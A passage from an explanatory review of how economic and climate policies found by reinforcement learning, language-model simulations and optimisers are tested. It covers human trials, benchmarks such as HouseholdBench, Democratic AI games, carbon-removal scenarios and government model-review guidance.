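Liu, Mou and colleagues take the poor predictions as evidence that the strategies don't just exploit the simulator's preferences. This is weak evidence, because an RL planner can exploit a flaw that nobody could have predicted through trial and error, by repeating whatever scored well. The matches with real amendments are better evidence, because legislators and regulators closed those loopholes without seeing the simulator. But the researchers built each simulated system from a rule whose loopholes they already knew, which may have made those loopholes easier to find.

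The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the real rule systems. The highest scores usually came early, but new loopholes kept appearing until the end despite the patches. Many patches prohibited only the visible form of a strategy, and later plans used the same underlying mechanism in wording that complied with the patch. Heavier penalties, which multiplied the negative terms in the score by up to 20, delayed the first successful exploit but barely reduced the share of loopholes that the search eventually found.

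A ministry could test an optimised tax schedule by using Miller's search to look for weaknesses in the economic model that recommended it and SocioHack to look for loopholes in the draft law that would put it into effect. Liu, Mou and colleagues describe the loopholes as hypotheses that experts must verify. If tax lawyers confirmed one, the ministry could rewrite the law or add the scheme to its model, supplying the avoidance term that the original tax simulation lacked. The ministry would still have to estimate the avoidance coefficient from the behaviour of real people, because the search does not measure how many taxpayers would use the scheme.

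## Tests with human participants and real-world data

Real people may respond to a policy in ways that nobody programmed into the simulation. Researchers can therefore check an optimised policy by paying people to play an online game that applies it. They can also compare a simulation's predictions with what households did when a real policy changed.

### The AI Economist's taxes with human players

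Zheng and colleagues tested a learned tax schedule on US-based participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants played the gathering-and-building game in groups of four. Each was due to play four five-minute episodes in random order, one under each tax system: no taxes, the US federal schedule, the Saez schedule and the learned one. They earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game. The first batch had 58 participants in 57 episodes, and the second had 57 participants in 68 episodes.

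The researchers had to simplify the game. They removed trading because people found every version of the trading screen too hard to use. They also stopped counting walking and gathering as effort, and counted building as 50% more effort than before. People produced much less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the tax brackets' income thresholds by three to keep all the brackets in use.

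In the first batch, the learned schedule scored about the same as the Saez schedule on equality times productivity, and its only statistically significant advantage was over having no taxes. In simulation, the planner had beaten the Saez formula by 16%. For the second batch, Zheng and colleagues reported weighted utility, which favours people with fewer coins. On that measure, the learned schedule beat all three alternatives.

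The tie doesn't prove that the simulated gain was spurious, because the participants played under a different policy. The simulated planner reset its rates every tax year as the economy changed, while the participants faced one fixed schedule, nicknamed the "Camelback" for its shape. Removing trade may also have helped the Saez schedule, which did badly in the simulation largely because its formula does not account for how taxes affect trade between workers.

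The trial was also too small to settle the matter. The researchers discarded episodes that produced fewer than 1,000 coins, which left 51 in the first batch, or about 13 per tax system. With so few episodes and such wide variation in productivity between them, the trial could have missed a real difference of 16%. The cutoff could also bias the results. Zheng and colleagues wanted to exclude people with bad connections, but it would also remove any episode in which a tax made people give up working.

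The participants also blocked each other's access to wood and stone, and sometimes trapped a rival in a corner, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues attribute this behaviour partly to the lack of trade, since a person who can't buy or sell materials has more reason to stop others from collecting them.

### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

The AI Economist's workers learned from scratch to maximise their utility. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead trained their planner on simulated players that imitate people. In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. One player receives 10 coins a round, and the other three each receive the same amount, between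 2 and 10.

Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others each put in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, and three standard rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Payout depends on | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing; shares are equal | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

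The first rule lets players live off others' contributions, the second preserves the initial inequality, and the third gives the rich player little reason to contribute.

The researchers looked for a more popular rule in five steps:

1. People played under various rules, and the researchers recorded their contributions and votes.
2. Neural networks learned to imitate these people.
3. An RL planner searched for the rule that would win the most votes from the imitators.
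4. New participants played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again for money.
5. The new data improved the imitators, and the cycle began again.

The final rule won 66.2% of the vote against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, its share against the liberal egalitarian rule was 47.4%, which is not reliably different from an even split. The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one but pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins.

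According to the preprint by Koster and colleagues, the learned rule also beat human designers. The designers were 61 former players who trained for about an hour to divide the fund and earned £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63.3% preferred the learned rule.

Another experiment by Koster and colleagues comes close to a controlled demonstration of model exploitation. They trained a second planner in the same way, but on simulated players that maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When incomes were unequal, this planner's rule gave little to the rich player and paid mainly the other three, who hold three of the four votes. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less, including the three players the rule favoured. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on simulated players that imitate people.

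Both planners had the same objective, so the difference must come from how they expected people to behave. The second rule would be a case of exploitation in the strict sense if it also won more votes than the first among the earnings-maximising players, which is likely because the planner trained on them. When all four players had equal incomes, the two rules were about equally popular, so researchers who had tested only those games would have concluded that the assumption of self-interest was harmless.

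### Sharing a common pool

Later work in the same line of research studied shared resources, such as fisheries. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave a planner a pool of 200 units to distribute among four players. Each player keeps some of what they receive and returns the rest to the pool, where it grows by 40%. The pool can't exceed 200 units, and the game ends if it is empty. The planner's objective is to maximise the total that players keep over the whole game.

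If the planner divides the pool equally, players can return nothing and still get their share, and the pool usually collapses. If it divides the pool in proportion to what each player last returned, a player who returns nothing once gets nothing from then on. When 40 groups played under the proportional rule, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but none of them ended with all four players still taking part.

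In 40 new groups, players kept about 150% more under the RL planner, again trained on imitators, than under the best simple rule. The gains were also more equal than under the proportional rule. The planner cut off players who returned nothing, but usually only for a few rounds, and then drew them back with a generous offer.

The researchers then wrote a rule that people could understand. With R units in the pool, player i receives

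w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · (i's share of the last round's returns), where w = (R/200)²²

When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units w is about 0.32, and at 150 it is practically zero, so the rule rewards contributors while the pool recovers.

Simulations predicted that this rule would do about as well as the RL planner, and it did when people played under it. This is better evidence for the simulation than a close fit to old data, because the researchers made the prediction before anyone had played under the rule. However, the rule was not entirely new to the imitators, because it blends equal and proportional sharing, and they had trained on games with many fixed blends of the two.

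Players later earned more under a retrained RL planner than under the simple rule, but their earnings were less equal. They preferred the simple rule, which they judged fairer and easier to understand. However, the instructions explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the RL planner's goal, so players may have preferred the simple rule partly because it had been explained to them.

In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. The amount they kept rose from the first game to the third under the planner but fell under the proportional rule, so inexperience doesn't seem to account for the planner's success. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks, where each participant is also a local pool that shares with its neighbours.

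### What a short game leaves out

Participants in the Democratic AI experiments played for 20 to 30 minutes and earned at most £8, according to the preprint. With so little at stake, they had no reason to pay for tax advice, so such a game could easily miss the kind of avoidance that ruins the 100% tax in section one's example. The players also couldn't borrow, set up a company or take their money elsewhere.

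Short games provide little evidence about slow effects. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues had people play 40 rounds, but used simulated players to estimate that the pool would last 271 rounds on average under their first RL planner, compared with 105 under the proportional rule.

The voting left out most of politics, including parties and lobbyists. Players had no reason to vote tactically, because the probability of playing a rule again equalled its share of the group's vote. Chance decided who was rich, and people may accept the redistribution of wealth gained by luck more readily than that of earned wealth. The preprint acknowledges that a majority vote can also neglect a minority, and states that the results don't support "AI government".

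*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the same researchers, explains that a planner needs a good model of people to find a good rule, but the data for that model must come from people playing under other rules. Repeated rounds of testing help, and one project that started from random rules needed about seven. Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that participants who know their behaviour will train the planner may try to steer it. Models trained to imitate people can also miss sudden shifts in group behaviour, such as the jump in telephone adoption once enough people owned one. According to the review, researchers in the field do not consider these designs ready for real use.

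For these reasons, a failure in such a game is usually more informative than a success. The rule that drove rich players to stop contributing failed with only a few pounds at stake, and larger stakes seem unlikely to make them more generous. A success is weaker evidence because the game leaves out most of the ways people could defeat the rule.

### Why good forecasts are not enough

Real economic data come from people with real money at stake. Researchers often calibrate a simulation on earlier years and check its predictions for later ones, as Mi and colleagues did with 2020 to 2025. This test catches models that fit only the years used to calibrate them. It is less informative if analysts try many models on the same later years and keep the best, because the optimiser's curse then applies to the test as well.

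Even a clean test can't show whether a model correctly predicts responses to a policy that is absent from the data, as in section one's tax example. Suppose a household spends 95% of what it spent last year plus a fraction m of any tax rebate. Models with m = 0.1 and m = 0.9 make identical forecasts for years without a rebate, but a government choosing the size of a rebate mainly needs to know m.

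*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of accuracy with six US household surveys. In the ordinary tasks, a model predicts things like a household's next spending figure from its history. In the policy-response tasks, it predicts how households reacted to tax rebates, stimulus payments, job losses and hypothetical changes. In the table, 1 is the error from assuming that nothing changes or that nobody responds, and lower is better. The researchers tuned two open Qwen models on ordinary tasks only, and averaged 16 predictions from each.

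| Model | Error on ordinary forecasts | Error on policy responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before tuning | 1.11 | 1.31 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after tuning | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, before tuning | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, after tuning | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no tuning | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| XGBoost, trained on each task | 0.84 | 0.79 |

After tuning, the small Qwen model forecasts ordinary behaviour slightly better than Fable 5.1, but it predicts policy responses less accurately than the assumption that nobody responds. A ministry that chose between these two models by their ordinary forecasts would pick the one that is worse at predicting policy responses. Huang and colleagues stress that the small model's gains carry over to policy responses, and its error there does fall from 1.31 to 1.13. Tuning improves the larger Qwen model's ordinary forecasts but not its predictions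 of policy responses. XGBoost, a conventional statistical method, predicts policy responses best, but it was trained on examples of each response, and no such examples exist for a policy that nobody has tried.

These scores measure errors for individual households, which can be misleading about totals. If 70% of households save a whole rebate and 30% spend all of it, the prediction with the smallest average error is that every household spends nothing, even though together they spend 30% of the money. A model could therefore have an error above 1 and still get the total effect about right. A simulation of the whole economy therefore also needs a test of its average responses.

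### Natural experiments and pilots

A natural experiment is an event that changes the policy some people face for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. In 2001 the US government mailed tax rebates over several weeks, in an order set by a digit of each taxpayer's Social Security number. Because the digit is unrelated to spending habits, researchers can measure the effect of the money by comparing the spending of households paid early with that of households paid late. HouseholdBench includes spending after these rebates among its tasks.

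When some households receive a rebate earlier than others, analysts can test a simulation by using it to predict the difference between the two groups, provided they leave the event out of the calibration. A wrong prediction is strong evidence against the simulated households. If the prediction is right, it supports the simulation for rebates of about that size, but is weaker evidence about how it handles a rebate ten times as large. The test cannot detect effects that reach everyone at once. For example, if the rebates pushed up prices, both groups faced the higher prices, so comparing them cancels out that effect.

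When no past event resembles the proposed policy, a government can pilot it in a few randomly chosen districts. Suppose it compares 20 pilot districts with 20 others, and income growth varies between districts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The estimated effect then has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so an apparent gain of 1 point could easily be due to chance. A pilot this size would reveal disastrous effects but could not confirm the modest gains that simulations often predict for optimised policies.

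Selection can bias pilots too. If the government ran ten such pilots of equally good policies, each with its own comparison districts, the best result would overstate its policy's true effect by about 1 point on average. Running a second pilot of the winner alone would remove this bias.

A pilot of a higher tax rate could overstate or understate how much avoidance there would be if the rate were permanent and national. People may shift income to the next district to escape a local tax, which they couldn't do if the tax were national. But they may not bother to learn complicated avoidance schemes for a tax that ends next year.

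### Language models as stand-ins for people

Human trials and pilots are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask language models to play the participants. Huang and colleagues found that the language model Fable 5.1, without training on the tasks, predicted policy responses with 14% less error than assuming no response. Models did about as well on data released after their training ended, so memory of the surveys probably doesn't explain their success. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and colleagues, which reports that language models can predict the results of social science experiments.

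The remaining errors matter for policy. One survey question asks people how much of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or donate. The median household answered 5%, while three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. The mean answer may well be higher than the median, but the models' average errors also show that they tend to exaggerate responses to policy. An optimiser that relied on the models would overrate tax cuts and cash payments as ways to raise spending.

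The models also predict too little variation between people. In one task, only half of the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but the three models predicted that 94% to 100% would be. They missed every worker who gave up looking for a job. A simulation built on these predictions would have far too much long-term unemployment, and a planner might spend heavily to fix a problem that exists only in the simulation.

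In *S2-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the largest of these simulations. They generated 500 million synthetic household profiles from survey data and trained a small language model on financial survey answers to make the households' decisions. A separate program keeps the accounts. In the main experiment, 12 million of the households each decided twice whether to make a large purchase on credit.

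The model correctly predicted 74.6% of the survey answers it had not seen, compared with 71.8% for always choosing the most common answer to each question. In a separate test on 1,060 real households, a larger model's average forecast of annual spending was 19.7% too low.

Changing the language of the questions had a much larger effect. Li, Wang and colleagues raised both the price of the desired purchase and the credit limit by half, and measured the change in consumption. Average consumption rose by 17,148 yuan with English inputs but by 1,194 yuan with Chinese inputs, although the model and the households' finances were the same. At least one of these figures must be a badly wrong prediction for real households, and a planner could draw opposite conclusions from them about whether to loosen credit.

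The 12-million-household experiment used only English. Its size doesn't cancel out the model's errors, because the same model generates every household's decisions. For example, all 2.4 million households headed by someone aged 65 or over postponed the purchase under both credit limits, although some real pensioners buy things on credit.

The length of the experiment also adds a bias. The loans run for 24 months, but the accounts cover only 12. A planner that maximised consumption over the simulated year would count the whole purchase and miss about half of the repayments.

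In a March 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao offer an explanation for such failures. Developers mostly train and judge these agents on whether they stay in character and sound plausible. But many different ways of making decisions fit the same description of a person. The language model fills in what the description leaves out, often with stereotypes, and a change of wording can change what it fills in.

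Li and Tao also argue that a society is more than conversations between agents. Prices, laws, what people can see and the order in which they act can all determine the outcome, and many simulations leave these to incidental choices in the code. They want researchers to write these mechanisms down explicitly so that others can test them. The separate accounts in S2-MAS partly do this, since they prevent households from spending money they don't have. The accounts don't help with the first problem, as the difference between English and Chinese shows.

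*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) raises a similar objection from economics. In most social simulations built from language models, prices don't adjust to balance supply and demand, and researchers rarely compare the results with national statistics. The paper proposes checking simulations against macroeconomic data. That would be an improvement, but a match with past GDP, like any other forecast record, is weak evidence that a simulation can predict the effects of a new policy.

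Simulated people may be more useful when nobody treats their behaviour as a forecast. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) gave five university emergency planners a simulated crowd of about 12,000 people to evacuate. The planners changed announcements and exits, watched what happened and asked individual agents why they had gone the wrong way. This revealed weaknesses in their plans that they had missed. They could use their own experience to judge whether a weakness was real, which a policy optimiser that only receives the crowd's scores can't do.

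## Optimised advice in public policy and how it is reviewed

No government or central bank appears to have adopted an economic policy because reinforcement learning or a language model found it in a simulation. There may be unreported cases, since ministries rarely publish every step behind a proposal. In August 2021, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* noted that real-world policymaking "has not seen adoption of machine learning methods at large". The paper called its own pandemic results "descriptive, not normative", and the AI Economist's designers had already said their tax schedules were not ready for real use. But governments have taken advice from older kinds of optimiser.

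### What governments have used

In most official tax analysis, politicians write a proposal and analysts run it through a microsimulation, with no automated search. Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* describes the models used by the Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center, a research group, and by official bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office. The most detailed models have thousands of adjustable inputs but include only a few behavioural responses, which modellers take from earlier research. In the Tax Policy Center's model, for instance, people report slightly less income when marginal rates rise, and high earners respond more.

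Brookings considers these models relatively accurate for small changes but much harder to assess for dramatic ones. An optimiser free to adjust thousands of inputs would do much of its searching among dramatic changes.

The AI Economist's simulated workers might one day supply the missing behaviour, but Brookings argues that they would need to be less rational and operate in a far more realistic economy. They search for the best response to a tax more persistently than any real person would, which probably makes them better at finding loopholes than at predicting how many people will use them.

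Central banks have come closer to using optimised policies. Federal Reserve staff have calculated interest-rate paths that minimise a loss function in FRB/US, the Fed's model of the US economy. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice chair, presented such a path in an April 2012 speech, *The Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy*. It kept the interest rate near zero until late 2015. Yellen treated the path as a benchmark and warned that it depended on a particular model and some unrealistic assumptions. The Fed began raising rates in December 2015, but the matching dates don't show that it followed the path, because it had never committed to doing so and had three more years of data by then.

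Central banks have published research on RL. In *Optimal Monetary Policy Using Reinforcement Learning*, a discussion paper from Germany's Bundesbank, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) trained interest-rate rules in models fitted to US data from 1987 to 2007. In a neural-network model of the economy, the learned rules cut the central bank's loss by more than 43%. This calculation assumes that the fitted equations would have stayed the same under the new rules, an assumption Lucas criticised. Hinterlang and Tänzer also tested the rules in DSGE models, where they still performed well.

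In the summer of 2020, Greece used a reinforcement learning system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Eva estimated infection rates for different groups of travellers from recent test results rather than a simulation, then divided the tests between groups with high estimated rates and groups whose rates were uncertain. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) reports that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have.

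If Eva overestimated the infection rate in one group, it tested that group more heavily, and the results soon corrected the estimate. A tax planner trained in a simulation gets no such correction, because the simulation repeats the same error. Governments can't easily copy Eva's approach for taxes, since they can't try a new tax reform every day and each one may take years to show its effects.

### Google DeepMind's twenty-four interventions

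Google DeepMind's 2026 paper *Economic Policy for AGI* uses an "automated, multi-agent evaluation methodology" to compare 24 labour, welfare and tax interventions. Governments could use these if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, displaced large numbers of workers. The scenarios range from mild disruption to a theoretical economy without human labour. The paper recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

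A negative income tax pays people whose income falls below a threshold. With a threshold of $20,000 and a rate of 50%, someone who earns $8,000 receives half of the $12,000 shortfall, or $6,000.

The paper calls its strategy "least regret", which usually means minimising the largest regret, as in robust decision making. Suppose retraining scores 9 under mild disruption and 2 under severe disruption, a universal payment scores 3 and 9, and a negative income tax scores 7 in both. The negative income tax is never the best option, but it is at most 2 points behind the best, while retraining can be 7 behind and the universal payment 6. If the negative income tax's true score under severe disruption is 2 instead of 7, it can also be 7 behind and loses its advantage.

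The recommendation therefore depends on how accurate the scores are. The paper's abstract doesn't give the scoring criteria or mention any check of the scores against expert judgement, an economic model or past reforms. It also doesn't say whether the agents simulate people or act as assessors. If they simulate people, they may exaggerate how strongly households respond to money, as language models tend to. If they act as assessors, there is no simulated economy to exploit, but the top-rated intervention's score is still likely to be too high because of the optimiser's curse. Among 24 equally good options with independent, normally distributed scoring errors, the highest score would be about 1.95 standard deviations too high on average.

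Agents built on the same language model probably share many of their errors, which would lower that figure but make the errors harder to detect. For example, they may overrate negative income taxes in every scenario, perhaps because economists have written so favourably about them. The policy would then appear robust, and running more agents of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies on agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, feasibility, and durability across scenarios. Any overall ranking depends on how much weight each criterion gets, which is for governments to decide. The essay comes from the DeepMind Institute, a platform whose pieces "should not be read as Google's official view" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

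### Carbon removal in climate-economy models

The best candidate for model exploitation in real policy advice comes from climate economics. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, collects hundreds of scenarios from models that combine the economy, energy, land use and the climate. Many of these models use an optimiser to choose the investments and emission cuts that meet a given climate target at the lowest total cost over the century.

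Many of the resulting scenarios cut emissions fairly slowly and then remove very large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air after 2050. The main method is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), in which power stations burn plants that absorbed carbon dioxide as they grew, then capture the gas and store it underground.

Discounting explains much of this preference. Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2080 will cost $200. A model that discounts future costs by 5% a year counts this as $11 in 2020, so it will postpone any cut that costs more than $11 a tonne in 2020. At a discount rate of 2%, the same removal counts as $61, so many more early cuts are worth making. *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues, 2019) found that lowering the rate from 5% to 2% reduced net negative emissions over the century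 by about 300 billion tonnes, compared with world emissions of roughly 40 billion tonnes a year.

The target date also matters because many older scenarios had to meet their target only in 2100, so the temperature could exceed it for decades without affecting the score. In models with perfect foresight, carbon removal is also certain to arrive on time and at the assumed price, so preparing for it to be late or more expensive would not improve the score.

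Of the 400 scenarios in the IPCC's database with at least an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C, 344 assumed large-scale carbon removal, according to *Duality in climate science* (Anderson, 2015). The IPCC's 2018 report, *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, shows how much the amount of removal varies between four illustrative pathways.

| Pathway | BECCS removal by 2100, billion tonnes | Land for energy crops in 2050, million km² |
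|---|---|---|
| Low energy demand | 0 | 0.2 |
| Broad shift to sustainability | 151 | 0.9 |
| Middle of the road | 414 | 2.8 |
| High energy demand, large overshoot | 1,191 | 7.2 |

The last pathway would need more than twice the area of India for energy crops.

The best-known criticism is in *The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016), which argued that the models in effect assume that BECCS in future decades, once discounted, costs less than deep cuts today. Relying on BECCS allows countries to keep burning fossil fuels while appearing to meet their commitments, and if it fails, the carbon dioxide is already in the air. The paper called this "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" and urged governments to plan assuming that removal will not work at scale.

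Modellers reply that a scenario is a conditional calculation, not a recommendation, and that they also ran their models without the technology. In the IPCC's 2014 report, excluding carbon capture and storage raised the median cost of an ambitious target by 138% in the four models that could still meet it. The other models produced no cost, so the median probably understates the difficulty. The figure also includes the effect of losing carbon capture at fossil-fuel plants, which is not carbon removal. Still, these runs show that the modellers knew how much their results depended on the technology.

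Researchers also changed the scenarios. *Alternative pathways to the 1.5 °C target reduce the need for negative emission technologies* (van Vuuren, Stehfest and colleagues, 2018) added options such as changes in diet and faster electrification. These greatly reduced the use of BECCS, although scenarios combining all the options still relied on new forests to absorb about 400 billion tonnes. *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* (Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues, 2019) proposed setting targets for peak warming instead of warming in 2100. *Cost and attainability of meeting stringent climate targets without overshoot* (Riahi, Bertram and colleagues, 2021) ran several models with limits on overshoot. In the results, near-term investment was higher and the economy gained in the long term.

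In the IPCC's 2022 report, the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot still rely on removing between 30 and 780 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide through BECCS by 2100.

This counts as model exploitation if plans with late removal would turn out worse than the plans with faster cuts that the models rank below them, which nobody can observe yet. Suppose a government can avoid a tonne of emissions now for $50 or plan to remove it in 2080 for $200, discounted at 5%. If removal has a 50% chance of working and costs nothing when it fails, waiting is the worse choice whenever a tonne left in the atmosphere does more than about $89 of harm in present value. A model that assumes removal will work ranks waiting as the better choice however large that harm is.

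There is good reason to suspect that the assumed supply of removal is wrong, because the optimiser relies on removal at a scale nobody has experience with. Smith, Geden and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* that all the newer methods, including BECCS, together remove about 1.3 million tonnes a year. In some of the IPCC's 2018 pathways, BECCS alone removes 8 billion tonnes a year by 2050. As with tax rates above 40%, the lack of data means that an error could go unnoticed, but it doesn't prove that there is one. I think this is a plausible but unproven case of model exploitation.

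The 2100 target date is instead a flaw in the objective. When Riahi and colleagues changed the target, the same kinds of model recommended different policies, so the date affected the advice. Exploiting the date amounts to reward hacking if the people who commissioned the advice also cared about warming before 2100. The 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of "holding" warming well below 2°C suggests that governments did care, but many of the criticised scenarios are older than the agreement. The discount rate is harder to call an error, since it partly expresses how much weight people today give to later generations.

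### Rules for reviewing models

In 2012 the British Department for Transport cancelled the award of a major rail franchise because officials had made costly errors in calculating how much financial backing the bidders needed. The government then reviewed the models used across its departments, and in 2015 the Treasury published the Aqua Book, the government's main guidance on the quality of models and other analysis. Under this guidance, analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality and objective, and its uncertainty should be understood and managed. Different people should commission, produce and check the analysis, and the amount of checking should be proportionate to the stakes.

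In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, for the banks they supervise. It did not govern economic advice to the government, but it was more specific than the Aqua Book about testing. It called for "effective challenge" by informed people with enough independence and authority to force changes. Validators were to examine a model's theory, compare its output with that of other models and check its predictions against results. They were also to try extreme inputs and look for conditions in which the model becomes unreliable.

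Academics who study how governments use models developed sensitivity auditing. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2013) set out its seven rules in *What do I make of your latinorum?*. Under these rules, reviewers look for hidden assumptions, find the sensitive ones before critics do, and vary uncertain inputs together instead of one at a time. They also ask whether the model addresses the right question and whose interests it serves. An auditor of the older climate scenarios would have asked why only the temperature in 2100 counted.

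| Guidance | How many policies did the optimiser try? | Did an independent model judge the winner? | Did anyone try to break the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aqua Book (2015) | Doesn't ask | Asks for independent checkers, but not necessarily a second model | Asks for tests of uncertainty in proportion to the stakes |
| SR 11-7 (2011) | Doesn't ask | Asks for independent validators and comparisons with other models | Yes, including extreme inputs |
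| Sensitivity auditing (2013) | Doesn't ask directly | Doesn't require one | Yes, mainly by attacking assumptions |

Any of the three could catch the 100% tax rate in section one's example. A reviewer only has to ask why half the tax base survives when people keep none of their income. A policy that is a large neural network is much harder to question this way. Trott and colleagues therefore used log-linear pandemic policies, whose weights show how strongly the policy responds to each indicator. The best of these policies reacted strongly to changes in recovery and vaccination rates, which a health official can assess. The researchers also suggest ruling out sudden changes, such as a doubling of tax rates, which would keep the optimiser closer to policies that governments understand.

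The first column matters because a reviewer can't interpret a winning score without knowing how many policies were tested. The 1.6% GDP gain in section two's example would look very convincing if only one policy had been tested, but chance alone produced it in a search over 1,000. The guidance understandably omits this number, because it was written for models that people used to assess a few options.

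The Treasury already makes a rough correction for another kind of over-optimistic estimate. In the Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, it tells officials to allow for optimism bias by raising cost estimates in line with overruns on past projects. The suggested increase for standard civil engineering is up to 44%. This resembles Smith and Winkler's method of adjusting an estimate towards what similar projects usually achieve. Policies designed by RL have no comparable record from which to calculate the correction.

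*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) gives investment analysts a way to adjust a trading strategy's measured performance for the number of strategies tried and how much their results varied. A ministry could ask anyone who submits an optimised policy for a record of their search, so that it can make a similar adjustment. The record should include the number of candidate policies, their scores and how similar they were, because similar policies share most of their errors. It should also include any earlier runs that the developers abandoned because they disliked the results.
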